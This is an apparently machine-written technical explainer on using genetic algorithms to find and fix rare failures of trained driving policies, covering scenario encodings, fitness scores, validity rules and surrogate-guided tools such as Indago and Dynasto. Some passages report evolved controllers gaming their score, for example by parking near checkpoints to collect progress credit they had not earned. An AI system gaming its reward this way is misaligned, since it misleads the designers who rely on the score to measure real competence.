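# Using evolutionary search to find and fix the rare failures of trained driving policies

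## What evolutionary refinement of a driving policy means

Evolutionary refinement of a driving policy uses a genetic algorithm to find the rare situations in which a trained policy fails, or to change the policy so that it stops failing in them. A driving policy is the controller, usually a neural network, that turns what the vehicle observes into actions such as steering and braking. A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the better ones. It is called refinement because the search starts from something machine learning has already produced, such as the record of a policy's failures during training.

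The situations of interest are edge cases, which are rare but fall within the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. Engineers describe these conditions through scenarios. A scenario is a full description of one test: the road, the starting positions and speeds, and what the other road users do. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and described the number of scenarios a vehicle may meet as virtually infinite. Engineers can't run them all, so they have to choose which ones to run.

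### How a driving policy learns

Most policies in this literature come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives a state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and outputs an action. The simulator then returns a new state and a numerical reward. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less.

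Biagiola and Tonella (2023) use a parking task that shows all the parts of the training setup in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. The policy controls throttle and steering. At every step it loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target space. It gains a fixed bonus for reaching the space and takes a large penalty for hitting a parked car. The episode ends when the car has parked with the right heading, when it collides, or when time runs out. The starting position, heading, target space and parked cars change from episode to episode so that the policy can't just memorise one manoeuvre. Training also produces a useful log of each scenario the policy met and whether it failed there.

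Training of this kind tends to miss rare failures because it optimises an average. If a crash is penalised 100 points and happens once in 10,000 episodes, it lowers the expected reward by 0.01 points per episode, and almost any small gain in speed or smoothness will outweigh that. Biagiola and Tonella trained their parking policy, a walking robot and a simulated self-driving car until each had succeeded in all of its last 100 episodes. They then tested each on 100 new random scenarios and still found about one failure per hundred.

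### The arithmetic of random testing

The obvious way to look for failures is to run the policy on randomly drawn scenarios. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of scenarios, finding the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average. That is about 71 runs for a policy that fails 1.4% of the time, and 100,000 runs for one that fails once in 100,000 scenarios.

Averages make the method look better than it is, because a tester can be unlucky. At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. Reducing that chance below 5% takes roughly $3/p$ runs, which is about 213 at the 1.4% rate and about 300,000 at one in 100,000. By the same formula, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

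Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how often trained controllers fail and how much random testing it takes to catch a failure. Their five driving policies, which steered a car around randomly generated tracks, hit a wall once in 200 to 2,700 episodes, with a median of 1,000. Five controllers for a simulated humanoid were much more reliable, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing that controller fall even once would have required over 300,000 episodes, more than its entire training. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid controllers by random testing, but 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36.

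How much of a problem this is depends on how long each run takes. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, report that a simulator run takes from tens of seconds to minutes. At a minute each, 71 runs take a little over an hour and 100,000 take more than two months on one machine. Testing on real roads is impractical. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver.

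Random testing works well for finding a first failure when the failure rate is 1.4%. More sophisticated methods are justified only when a policy fails far less often or when testers want to find many different failures.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm, by hand

A genetic algorithm repeats a short cycle. The tester first encodes each candidate as a list of numbers, called its genes. Each candidate then gets a fitness, the score that the search is meant to improve. Selection picks parents, with better odds for fitter candidates. Crossover exchanges genes between two parents to make children, and mutation changes some of the children's genes at random. The survival step determines which candidates go on to the next round. A common rule is to pool parents and children, rank them by fitness and keep the highest-ranked.

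A small invented example shows the cycle at work. The policy's car follows another car on a two-lane highway. The other car is doing 20 m/s and brakes to a halt as the test begins. Three genes describe the scenario: the gap between the cars in metres, the speed of the policy's car in metres per second, and the other car's lane (0 for the same lane, 1 for the neighbouring one). Suppose that both cars brake at 5 m/s² and that this policy reacts after one second. A car braking at that rate from speed $v$ stops in $v^2/10$ metres, so the other car rolls on for 40 m, and the distance left between the two at the end is

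$$d = \text{gap} + 40 - v - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

If the other car is in the neighbouring lane, the road ahead is clear and the simulator records its maximum value of 100 m. A smaller $d$ means a fitter scenario, and a negative $d$ means a crash.

| Scenario | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Lane | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 55 | 22 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Parent B | 35 | 28 | 1 | 100 |
| Child C, after crossover | 55 | 28 | 1 | 100 |
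| Child D, after crossover | 35 | 22 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Child C, after mutation | 50 | 28 | 1 | 100 |
| Child D, after mutation | 35 | 24 | 0 | −6.6 |

Crossover here cuts both parents after the first gene and swaps the remainders. Child D gets B's short gap together with A's speed and lane, and comes within 4.6 m of a collision. Mutation then raises D's speed from 22 to 24 m/s, and D crashes. It also shortens C's gap, which does nothing, since C's other car is in the wrong lane. If two candidates survive each round, they are D and A, and the next generation breeds from a scenario that already produces a crash. (A real search would run the simulator only on the finished children; the two middle rows are there to show the working.)

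Parent B had the worst possible score but supplied the gene that mattered, its short gap. A rule that always picked the top candidates would have discarded that gene, which is why parent selection is usually partly random.

Real searches differ mainly in scale. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), a testing method for highway driving, encodes a two-car scenario in eleven genes and keeps a population of 100. It rescales every gene to lie between 0 and 1 with $x = (p - p_{\min})/(p_{\max} - p_{\min})$, where $p$ is now the raw value of the gene, so that one mutation rule works for metres, angles and lanes. It rounds lanes back to whole numbers. A speed of 22 m/s in a permitted range of 20 to 29 becomes 0.22. *Dynasto*'s crossover gives children gene values close to their parents' instead of cutting the list. Biagiola and Tonella cut the list, and they accept a changed scenario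 only if it is still solvable, which rules out a parking test with a car already in the target space.

The search depends on a graded score. Suppose fitness were 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate were one in 100,000. A random starting population of 100 would contain 0.001 crashes on average, so every candidate would score 0 and selection could not favor one over another. Uesato and colleagues gave this reason for not using the classical methods of rare-event search, which need a continuous score. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring near misses, for example with the distance $d$ above, or by starting from a model or a population that already carries information about where failures lie.

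### What evolution can refine

Most often, the tester evolves the scenarios a policy faces and keeps the policy itself, called the policy under test, fixed. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, can fill the first population with scenarios from the training log in which the policy failed. It estimates fitness with a surrogate model, a learned predictor of test outcomes that takes little compute and replaces most simulator runs.

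Evolution can also work on the output of a second trained model, which may be an adversary or a test generator. An adversary is a controller trained to drive another vehicle so that the policy under test fails. Dynasto records the adversary's actions in runs that ended in a crash, then replays them while evolving starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. In RIGAA, the method of Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, a generator trained by reinforcement learning lays out difficult roads, which make up part of the first population.

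The remaining target of the search is the policy's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. Each candidate is a complete driving policy, and fitness measures how well it drives.

Of these kinds of evolution, only evolving the policy's weights can repair the policy. Evolving scenarios or an adversary's output finds failures but leaves the policy unchanged. Ordinary training can also make the repair. Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing scenarios their searches had found, and all three controllers learned to handle them. Evolving the weights does not automatically repair rare failures. If the fitness runs consist of ordinary traffic, a policy that crashes once in 100,000 scenarios will score the same as one that never crashes, so the genetic algorithm will miss the same failures as the original training.

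### Two senses of edge-case coverage

"Edge-case coverage" can mean either test coverage or policy competence. Test coverage is how much of the range of scenarios or failure modes a set of tests has reached. (A failure mode is a group of failures that share the same pattern of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking.) Policy competence is how well the policy handles rare situations.

Test coverage and driving competence can change independently. For each of the two controllers they tested, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues grouped roughly 200 distinct failures into about 12 failure modes. Finding each new mode increased their test coverage but didn't improve the controllers' driving. Retraining a policy on one known mode improves its driving without increasing test coverage.

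Confusing changes in the policy with changes in the search leads testers to misread failure counts. Suppose a search finds 40 failures in one version of a policy and 10 in the next. The policy may have improved, or the second search may have got stuck in a small part of the scenario space. To tell which, a tester has to keep either the search or the policy fixed, by running the same search with the same budget on both versions, or different searches on the same version.

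Tests can also cover only a small fraction of the possible scenarios. Even for two cars on a straight road, Dynasto's encoding has eleven genes. Six are continuous, four are two-way lane choices, and the last selects which recorded adversary behaviour to replay. Dividing each continuous gene into ten steps gives 16 million combinations for every recorded behaviour. At a minute per run, simulating all the combinations for that one behaviour would take 30 years.

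### From evolved drivers to hybrid search

The use of genetic algorithms to find and repair failures in autonomous vehicles has roots in the 1990s. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) subjected vehicle controllers to simulated faults and used a genetic algorithm to search for the smallest set of faults that degraded performance and the largest set that the controller could tolerate. In *Evolution of an artificial neural network based autonomous land vehicle controller*, Baluja (1996) evolved neural networks to steer Carnegie Mellon University's NAVLAB road vehicles. The evolved networks did better in unseen situations than networks trained by backpropagation, the standard gradient method, but evolving them took a lot of computation, which Baluja looked for ways to reduce.

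Racing games became a convenient testbed in the mid-2000s. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas evolved drivers for a simulated radio-controlled car, scoring each by how far along the track it got in 500 time steps. For the neural-network drivers, each generation had 100 candidates. They replaced the less fit half with copies of the fitter half, then added small random numbers to the weights of all but the best two, without using crossover. Only one of the five controller designs learned to race well, a neural network that received sensor readings from the car's own viewpoint.

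The failures in that experiment show that evolution improves the score the designer wrote down, under the conditions the designer tested. Networks that received only the elapsed time evolved to bounce off the walls at angles that took them a little more than halfway round the track. When the starting position varied, this stopped working and their scores fell almost to zero. Another controller drove into a walled box in the middle of the track, where it came close enough to the checkpoints to be credited with progress it had not made.

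The choice of fitness function also matters when testing driver assistance systems. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, Bühler and Wegener (2004) found that the search converged faster with a fitness function based on area than with one based on distance. In the second half of the 2010s, this kind of testing moved into detailed 3D simulators. Zhong and colleagues collected 32 such studies, and about a third of those dated 2016 to 2020 used an evolutionary algorithm. The evolutionary studies tested systems ranging from emergency-braking assistants to the full driving system Apollo.

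According to Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, testers who wanted to start those searches with a better-than-random population usually had to write the scenarios by hand or reuse ones from an earlier search. Hybrids of reinforcement learning and genetic search, which appeared around 2023, get that head start from a trained model or its training data. Indago and RIGAA both date from that year. On a lane-keeping system, RIGAA found 23.6% more failures than AmbieGen and 83.2% more than Frenetic, two established road generators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) lists RIGAA alongside DeepCollision, which uses reinforcement learning to generate driving conditions likely to cause a crash.

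Dynasto, from March 2026, found 60% to 70% more valid failures than its adversary did alone on the same budget. A valid failure is one that a competent driver could have avoided. The gain is large, but the test was limited to a two-lane highway in a 2D simulator, with one other car and two controllers that had trained for only 8,000 steps.

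## Defining the test scenario, the failure and the score

Before running a search, a tester must decide how to write a scenario as genes, which outcomes count as failures, and how to score the tests that don't fail. A mistake in any of these choices does more harm in a genetic search than in random testing, because the search breeds new tests from those that score well, including any that score well only because of the mistake.

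### Writing a scenario as genes

For a lane-keeping system, the thing to vary is the road. In RIGAA, Humeniuk and colleagues build each road from a list of segments. A segment has a type (straight, left turn or right turn), a length from 5 to 50 if it is straight, and an angle from 5 to 85 degrees if it turns. One of their examples has five segments:

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
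| Type | straight | right | right | right | straight |
| Length | 15 | – | – | – | 5 |
| Angle (degrees) | – | 60 | 60 | 75 | – |

A smooth curve through the resulting points forms a two-lane road on a 200 m by 200 m map. The number of segments can vary but rarely needs to exceed 30. Mutation either swaps two segments or changes one value in one segment.

For a highway encounter, the search varies the cars while keeping the road fixed. Dynasto uses eleven genes, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. One selects a recorded adversary behaviour, and the other ten give the starting position, lane, heading, speed and target lane of each of the two cars. Suppose the policy's car starts at 270 m in the right-hand lane (lane 1), pointing straight down the road at 25 m/s. The permitted ranges are 247 to 304 m, lane 0 or 1, −0.08 to 0.08 radians and 20 to 29 m/s, so these four genes become 0.40, 1, 0.5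 and 0.56.

Mutation affects the two encodings differently. Changing one number in the vector moves one car or alters its speed, and leaves the rest of the starting scene unchanged. In the segment list, each segment begins where the previous one ended, so cutting the second segment's angle from 60 to 30 degrees rotates the rest of the road by 30 degrees. A small mutation can therefore produce a very different road, or one that is impossible to drive. An advantage of the list is that crossover can copy a run of awkward bends into another road intact.

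Neither encoding specifies what the other car does from moment to moment. Dynasto takes that from its recordings. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues) encodes it directly. Each gene is a manoeuvre by one car at one time, such as a lane change or a new target speed, and crossover swaps one car's whole sequence of manoeuvres into another scenario. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to write scenarios on a grid of eight cells around the policy's car. Each of two other cars gets a target cell and a speed for every ten seconds of a one-minute run. The grid keeps the other cars close enough to affect the policy's car, but also makes it very easy to put one right beside it.

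### Keeping scenarios possible

In RIGAA, a valid road must stay on the map, have no turns that are too sharp, and not cross itself. The example road above turns right by 195 degrees in total, so it already doubles back, and one or two more right turns could make it cross its first segment. All three constraints are geometric, so a program can check them before running the simulator. During training, RIGAA's road generator loses 50 points of reward for each invalid road it produces.

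For cars, most constraints limit the range of a value. Dynasto limits heading to 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees), so no car starts sideways. Ghazal and colleagues clip speeds and grid cells to their permitted ranges and discard any scenario with the wrong format.

Li and colleagues also require every vehicle to be in a safe state at time zero, because range limits alone don't guarantee a fair start. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, found that they needed this condition too when they turned the highway scenarios of ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, into logical formulas. Their early trials left it out, and most of the formulas were trivially true for some recordings, such as those that began with the cars already too close. In their data from German motorways, 99,656 pairs of cars were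 dangerously close at some point, but only 32,398 of them had first been safe for at least 0.6 seconds.

Dynasto's rules include no safe-start condition, so only its starting ranges can prevent unsafe starts. The paper misprints the range for the adversary's starting position, giving a minimum of 395 m and a maximum of 364 m. If the two numbers were swapped, the adversary always starts at least 60 m ahead of the policy's car. If 395 should be 295, which would match the positions used to train the adversary, the two cars could start overlapping. Anyone rerunning the method should first find out which range is correct.

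### Scoring the tests that don't fail

RIGAA counts a lane-keeping test as a failure when more than 85% of the car is outside its lane. A road's fitness is the largest share of the car that was outside the lane at any moment in the test. Randomly generated roads averaged 35%, well below the failure threshold. The search can still select a road that scores 60% over one that scores 20%, whereas both would get the same pass/fail score.

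For collisions, Li and colleagues use what they call the safety potential,

$$\delta = d_{\text{free}} - d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{free}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop with comfortable braking. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², a car needs 40 m. With 55 m of clear road, $\delta$ is 15 m. If another car pulls in and leaves only 35 m, it drops to −5 m. The fitness of a scenario is the lowest $\delta$ in the whole run, sampled four times a second, so a long quiet drive can't average away one bad moment.

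Many testers derive such scores from temporal logic. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about measurements over time, such as "the speed stays above 5 m/s from second 2 to second 3". Each statement is true or false for a recorded run, but testers can also compute a robustness score, which is positive if the statement is true, negative if it is false, and further from zero the wider the margin.

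A formula can be correct as a true/false test and still make a bad score. Reimann and colleagues found this problem in their own definition of danger. In simplified form, it requires the distance $D$ from one car to the car ahead to be at least 0 and at most some threshold, say 40 m. The usual robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, here $\min(D,\ 40 - D)$. That gives 10 at a distance of 30 m, 20 at 20 m, and only 5 at 5 m. A search that maximised this score would hold the cars 20 m apart, because the score falls if they move any closer. Reimann and colleagues fixed this by comparing reciprocals, so the score becomes $1/D - 1/40$, which keeps rising until the cars crash.

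Even a well-behaved distance score narrows the search. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, argue that existing methods concentrate on scenarios close to a collision and leave many other hazards unexplored. Their method first searches for conflicts, an intermediate step toward a collision, and then mutates them into collisions. On the driving system Apollo, it found up to 12 types of collision in a single run, twice as many as the best existing methods they compared.

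### Which crashes count

A crash is informative about the policy only if the policy could have avoided it. To separate valid from invalid failures automatically, Humeniuk and colleagues based Dynasto's rules on ISO 34502. The standard defines 24 scenarios by combining three kinds of road section, two behaviours of the tested vehicle (keeping its lane or changing it) and four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up or slowing down). Dynasto covers four cases on the main highway in which the adversary starts the manoeuvre.

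After each crash, a program checks the recording against three formulas. In the table, $\Diamond_{[0,T_c]}$ means "at some time between the start and the collision" and $\wedge$ means "and". "Unsafe" means that the cars were closer than the required safe distance when the manoeuvre began.

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cut-in | $\Diamond_{[0,T_c]}(\text{CutIn} \wedge \text{Unsafe})$ | The adversary moved into the policy's lane, ahead of it, with too little room. |
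| Unsafe braking | $\Diamond_{[0,T_c]}(\text{Ahead} \wedge \text{Unsafe} \wedge \text{Brake} \wedge \text{SameLane})$ | The adversary was ahead in the same lane, too close, and braked. |
| Rear hit | $\Diamond_{[0,T_c]}(\text{Behind} \wedge \text{Accelerate} \wedge \text{SameLane})$ | The adversary was behind in the same lane and accelerated. |

If any of these is true, the crash is invalid; otherwise it is a valid failure. A cut-in from directly alongside is always invalid because it violates the required sideways clearance. The developers calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

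Much depends on the safe distance. For a leader at speed $v_l$ and a follower at speed $v_f$ in the same lane, Dynasto uses

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_l^2}{a_l} - \frac{v_f^2}{a_f}\right) + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

with a reaction time $\tau$ of 0.2 s and a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ of 5 m. The paper describes $a_l$ and $a_f$ as maximum decelerations and sets both to −5 m/s². The minus sign matters. Take a follower at 25 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s:

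$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{400}{-5} - \frac{625}{-5}\right) + 25 \times 0.2 + 5 = 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 \text{ m}.$$

The 22.5 m is the difference between the follower's stopping distance (62.5 m) and the leader's (40 m). The follower covers another 5 m before it reacts, and the last 5 m is the margin. Someone who enters the deceleration as a positive 5, which is how most people would write it, gets −12.5 m. No real gap is smaller than that, so the program would pass this cut-in as safe however close it was. (The paper's formula for sideways distance also needs correcting: its 2 m minimum sits inside a denominator, where it is added to an acceleration.)

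Other reasonable formulas give quite different answers. Reimann and colleagues use the distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for assigning responsibility in traffic. RSS assumes that the follower may still be accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes only comfortably, while the leader brakes as hard as it can. With their parameters, the same two cars need about 56 m. So if an adversary cuts in at 40 m and the policy hits it, the crash is a valid failure under Dynasto's rule but the adversary's fault under a rule based on this RSS distance.

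### How a search exploits a loose definition

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, counted any collision as a failure. They used reinforcement learning to train a search that controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in an approaching car's sensors. The search lost 10,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus 1,000 times the remaining distance between car and pedestrian. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions the search found. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car.

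They then changed the definition so that a collision counted only if the car had broken the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. Every run they recorded now included some improper driving, and in most of them it took up over a quarter of the time. One of these runs showed a real failure, in which sensor noise caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it.

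Genetic algorithms do the same thing. Ghazal and colleagues compared their method with PAFOT, an earlier genetic algorithm that searches the same kind of grid. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, an average of 179 against 136, but its count varied widely between runs. They suggest it varied because some runs settled on placing a car immediately next to the policy's car, which produces a burst of near-instant crashes.

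They also labelled each crash as avoidable or not. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to the side, or more than $v^2/(2 \times 6.5) + 1.5$ metres of clear road ahead, where $v$ is its speed in m/s. About 31% of PAFOT's crashes were avoidable by this test. For their own method, the share was 40% when the tested car drove at up to 60 mph and 80% when its target speed was 20% lower. Some of that increase may come from the test itself, since the clear road it requires falls from about 57 m at 60 mph to 37 m at 48 mph. They chose the thresholds by judgment and call the result weak evidence that a crash exposes a fixable fault.

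Dynasto builds validity into the score instead of filtering afterwards. At every time step in which the current distance $d_c$ is below the safe distance, the run earns

$$R_{\text{coll}} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}} - d_c}{d_{\text{safe}}}.$$

A valid crash then adds 30 points. An invalid one adds

$$-\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(t_m) - d_c(t_m)}{5},$$

where $t_m$ is the moment the adversary began its unsafe manoeuvre. The total trains the adversary and also serves as the genetic algorithm's fitness.

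With the earlier safe distance of 32.5 m, an adversary that cuts in at 10 m and causes a crash loses 4.5 points, and one that cuts in at 30 m loses 0.5. The penalty shrinks as the manoeuvre gets closer to being fair, which guides the search from invalid crashes towards valid ones. The 30-point bonus has to be large because an adversary can score well without crashing. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m, and an adversary that stays 5 m away for a full 40-step run collects 20 points without a crash.

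As printed, the penalty can become a bonus. The rear-hit rule has no distance condition, so the adversary may start accelerating from well outside the safe distance. If it starts 40 m back when the safe distance is 10 m, the penalty term comes to plus 6 points. Capping the term at zero would prevent this.

### When the rules are too strict

Strict rules can also exclude crashes that matter. In one failure that Li and colleagues found in Apollo, a car overtakes fast and very close, cuts in and slows down, and Apollo hits it from behind. Dynasto's cut-in rule would probably exclude this crash. Li and colleagues count it as a real fault because a human driver would usually see the overtaking car's intention early and ease off before it moved across. They also cite a similar accident that the self-driving company Pony.AI reported to the California authorities.

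The disagreement is about when the policy should start to react. Dynasto's formula assumes it starts when the adversary changes lane. A competent driver starts earlier, so the formula classifies some avoidable crashes as unavoidable, and the rules will miss any policy whose weakness is that it fails to anticipate.

Close cut-ins are also common. Reimann and colleagues studied German data on human drivers on ordinary motorways. Among the 32,398 pairs of cars that went from safe to dangerous, they counted 4,091 cases of one car cutting in ahead of another inside the RSS distance, or 9,364 including cars that ended up alongside or behind. The RSS distance is cautious, and many of those cut-ins may have left enough room by Dynasto's formula, but a policy will meet some that didn't. Driving systems do have trouble with cut-ins. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous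 Vehicles* (2025) tested the driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation, and it failed 8 of 14 scenarios, including one in which a vehicle cut in.

Dynasto's rules are even stricter as worded, because each one checks for an event at any time before the collision, whether or not that event caused it. Suppose the adversary brakes too close in front, the policy avoids a crash, and several seconds later the policy changes lane into the adversary's side. The crash is the policy's fault, but the earlier braking makes it invalid. Requiring the unsafe manoeuvre to happen within a few seconds of the collision would fix most of these cases.

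A tester can label the remaining crashes instead of deleting them, as Ghazal and colleagues do. The fitness function can stay strict, so the population doesn't fill up with ambushes, while the archive keeps every crash along with the speeds and the distance at which the adversary began its maneuver. If engineers later decide that the policy should handle a cut-in at 25 m, they can relabel the archive without rerunning the search.

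## Starting the search from the policy's own training record

A policy that now fails once in 100,000 scenarios failed far more often during training, and its training log records those failures. One family of testing methods starts from that log and assumes that the scenarios in which weaker versions of the policy failed point to weaknesses in the final one. If that is true, the tester gets thousands of labelled examples without any extra simulator runs.

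Failures logged during training may not show where the trained policy still fails, because training may have fixed exactly those weaknesses and created new ones near the end. Failures from the very start of training are of little use, because an untrained policy acts almost at random and crashes in any scenario.

### Predicting failures from weaker policies

Uesato and colleagues built a failure predictor on this assumption. Their median humanoid controller fell too rarely for a network to learn which starting positions are dangerous, so they used episodes from training instead. The network learned to predict the probability of failure, $f(x, \theta)$, from each episode's scenario $x$ and a description $\theta$ of the policy at that moment, such as how far training had progressed.

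They explain why this can work with a simplified case. Suppose the probability splits into two factors,

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where $g$ is how hard the scenario is and $h$ is how failure-prone the policy is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its episodes supply 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The value of $h$ for the final policy stays uncertain, but a search doesn't need it, since multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Real policies don't split this neatly. If the final policy has a weakness that no earlier version had, the predictor has no examples of it.

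To search, they drew a batch of random scenarios, ran the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and drew a new batch if the policy passed. We call this procedure "ranking". They preferred it to searching all possible scenarios for the highest predicted probability, because the predictor may be badly wrong at its own maximum and fresh batches add variety. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as ranking to make a driving policy fail, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

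They also tried replaying the scenarios that had failed in training, most recent first. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing, but one of the five controllers no longer failed on any of the old scenarios. On the driving task, the test distribution could produce fewer than 20 of the logged scenarios, and the policies passed all of those. Ranking scenarios with the predictor still found failures quickly there, so the predictor had learned something more general than a list of old crashes.

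The same predictor can estimate how often a policy fails, which a count of failures from a targeted search cannot. The tester draws ordinary random scenarios, keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs $T$ of the ones kept. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $Z$ is the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over ordinary scenarios. Dividing by $\sqrt{f}$ undoes the bias towards hard scenarios. On the driving task, 750 runs were enough to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, against 11,000 for random testing. The correction works only if the tester knows how likely each scenario was to be selected. A genetic algorithm gives no such probability, so its failure counts can't be turned into a failure rate this way.

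### Indago, step by step

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, keeps the learned predictor but replaces the random batches with a search. In its parking task, for example, a scenario has four genes: the target space, the car's starting heading (as a fraction of a full turn), the set of occupied spaces, and the starting position.

Indago first pairs each scenario in the training log with whether the policy failed in it. It then drops the earliest episodes. Biagiola and Tonella tuned how many to drop, and got the best classifiers by dropping the first 50% of the log on the parking task, 30% on a driving task and 10% on a walking robot.

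Next it trains a small neural network to tell failures from passes. Failures are rare, so a network could score well by predicting a pass every time. To prevent this, Indago weights each example by

$$W_c = \frac{N}{2\,n_c},$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $n_c$ is the number in the example's class. Removing the first 30% of the parking log, for instance, leaves about 6,150 episodes, of which 206 are failures. Each failure then gets a weight of 14.9 and each pass a weight of 0.52, so one failure counts for as much as 29 passes.

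The search uses the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the fitness. This provides a graded score even though the log contains only passes and failures, and candidates can be evaluated without running the simulator. The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. On held-out parking scenarios, only 24% of those it flagged were failures, and it caught just 17% of all failures. Biagiola and Tonella prioritized fewer false alarms over a higher catch rate when choosing the classifier, because the search only needs a direction to move in.

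The first population consists of recorded failures, again without the earliest ones. The final policy may now handle many of these, but perhaps with little margin. Suppose it once failed with the target at space 20, a car parked in the adjacent space 19, and a starting heading of 0.0. It may have since learned to park there, but changing the heading to 0.5, so that the car starts facing the opposite way, could make the policy fail again.

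Crossover works as in the earlier highway example, with the cut at a random point. To mutate a candidate, Indago computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each input, which measures how much a small change in that input would alter the predicted chance of failure. It then changes the most influential input in the direction that raises the prediction. From time to time, it replaces the worst candidates with more failures from the log.

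When the time limit is up, Indago runs the policy on only the highest-scoring candidate. The limit was 5 seconds for the parking and walking robot tasks and 30 seconds for the driving task. Each search produces one test, so a tester who wants 100 tests must run 100 searches.

### What Indago found

Biagiola and Tonella used three test beds, the first of which is the parking task above. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to keep walking, and the scenario is 47 numbers for the starting positions and velocities of its joints. In DonkeyCar, a car steers by camera along a road described by twelve pairs of commands and values, such as a left turn and its length. Biagiola and Tonella ran the experiment ten times, and each method proposed 100 tests each time. The table gives the average number of failures.

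| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from recorded failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from random scenarios | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm from recorded failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying recorded failures, no search | 31 | 1 | 13 |

(Hill climbing improves one scenario at a time by generating several mutated versions and keeping the best. All three searches in the table used the gradient-guided mutation.)

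The paper's main result is that Indago finds 50% more failures than ranking (called "sampling" in the paper). That figure is hill climbing's average over the three test beds, and on Parking the gain was zero. The genetic algorithm found nearly four times as many failures as ranking, but they were more similar to each other, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing unless only the number of failures matters.

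Most of the genetic algorithm's advantage came from its starting population. When it started from random scenarios, with the same classifier and mutation rule, it did no better than ranking on any of the three. On Parking, replaying the old failures beat every search.

The quality of the classifier matters too. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, Braszczyński (2025) represented each parking scenario as a small grid, like a low-resolution picture of the car park, and trained an image-recognition network on these grids. The genetic algorithm guided by this network found an average of 25.8 failures per run, compared with 15.0 with Indago's original type of classifier.

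Biagiola and Tonella also tested what happens when the old failures no longer help much. They trained new policies in easier conditions, for example with no parked cars, so that the policies became robust to the failures in their own logs. Replaying those failures caused only one or two failures per 100 tests, while hill climbing from random scenarios, guided by the classifier, found about three on each test bed.

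These logs contained only 17 failures on Parking and 13 on DonkeyCar, so they also tried a surrogate model that predicts how close the policy came to failing. On DonkeyCar it predicted how far the car strayed from the centre of the road, and on Humanoid how close the robot came to falling. The count rose to 10 on DonkeyCar and 12 on Humanoid. On Parking, where they used episode length, it stayed at three. A long episode may just mean that the car started far from its space. A near-miss score is useful when the logs contain few failures, but it has to be based on a measure that tracks danger.

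### STARLA: starting from runs of the finished policy

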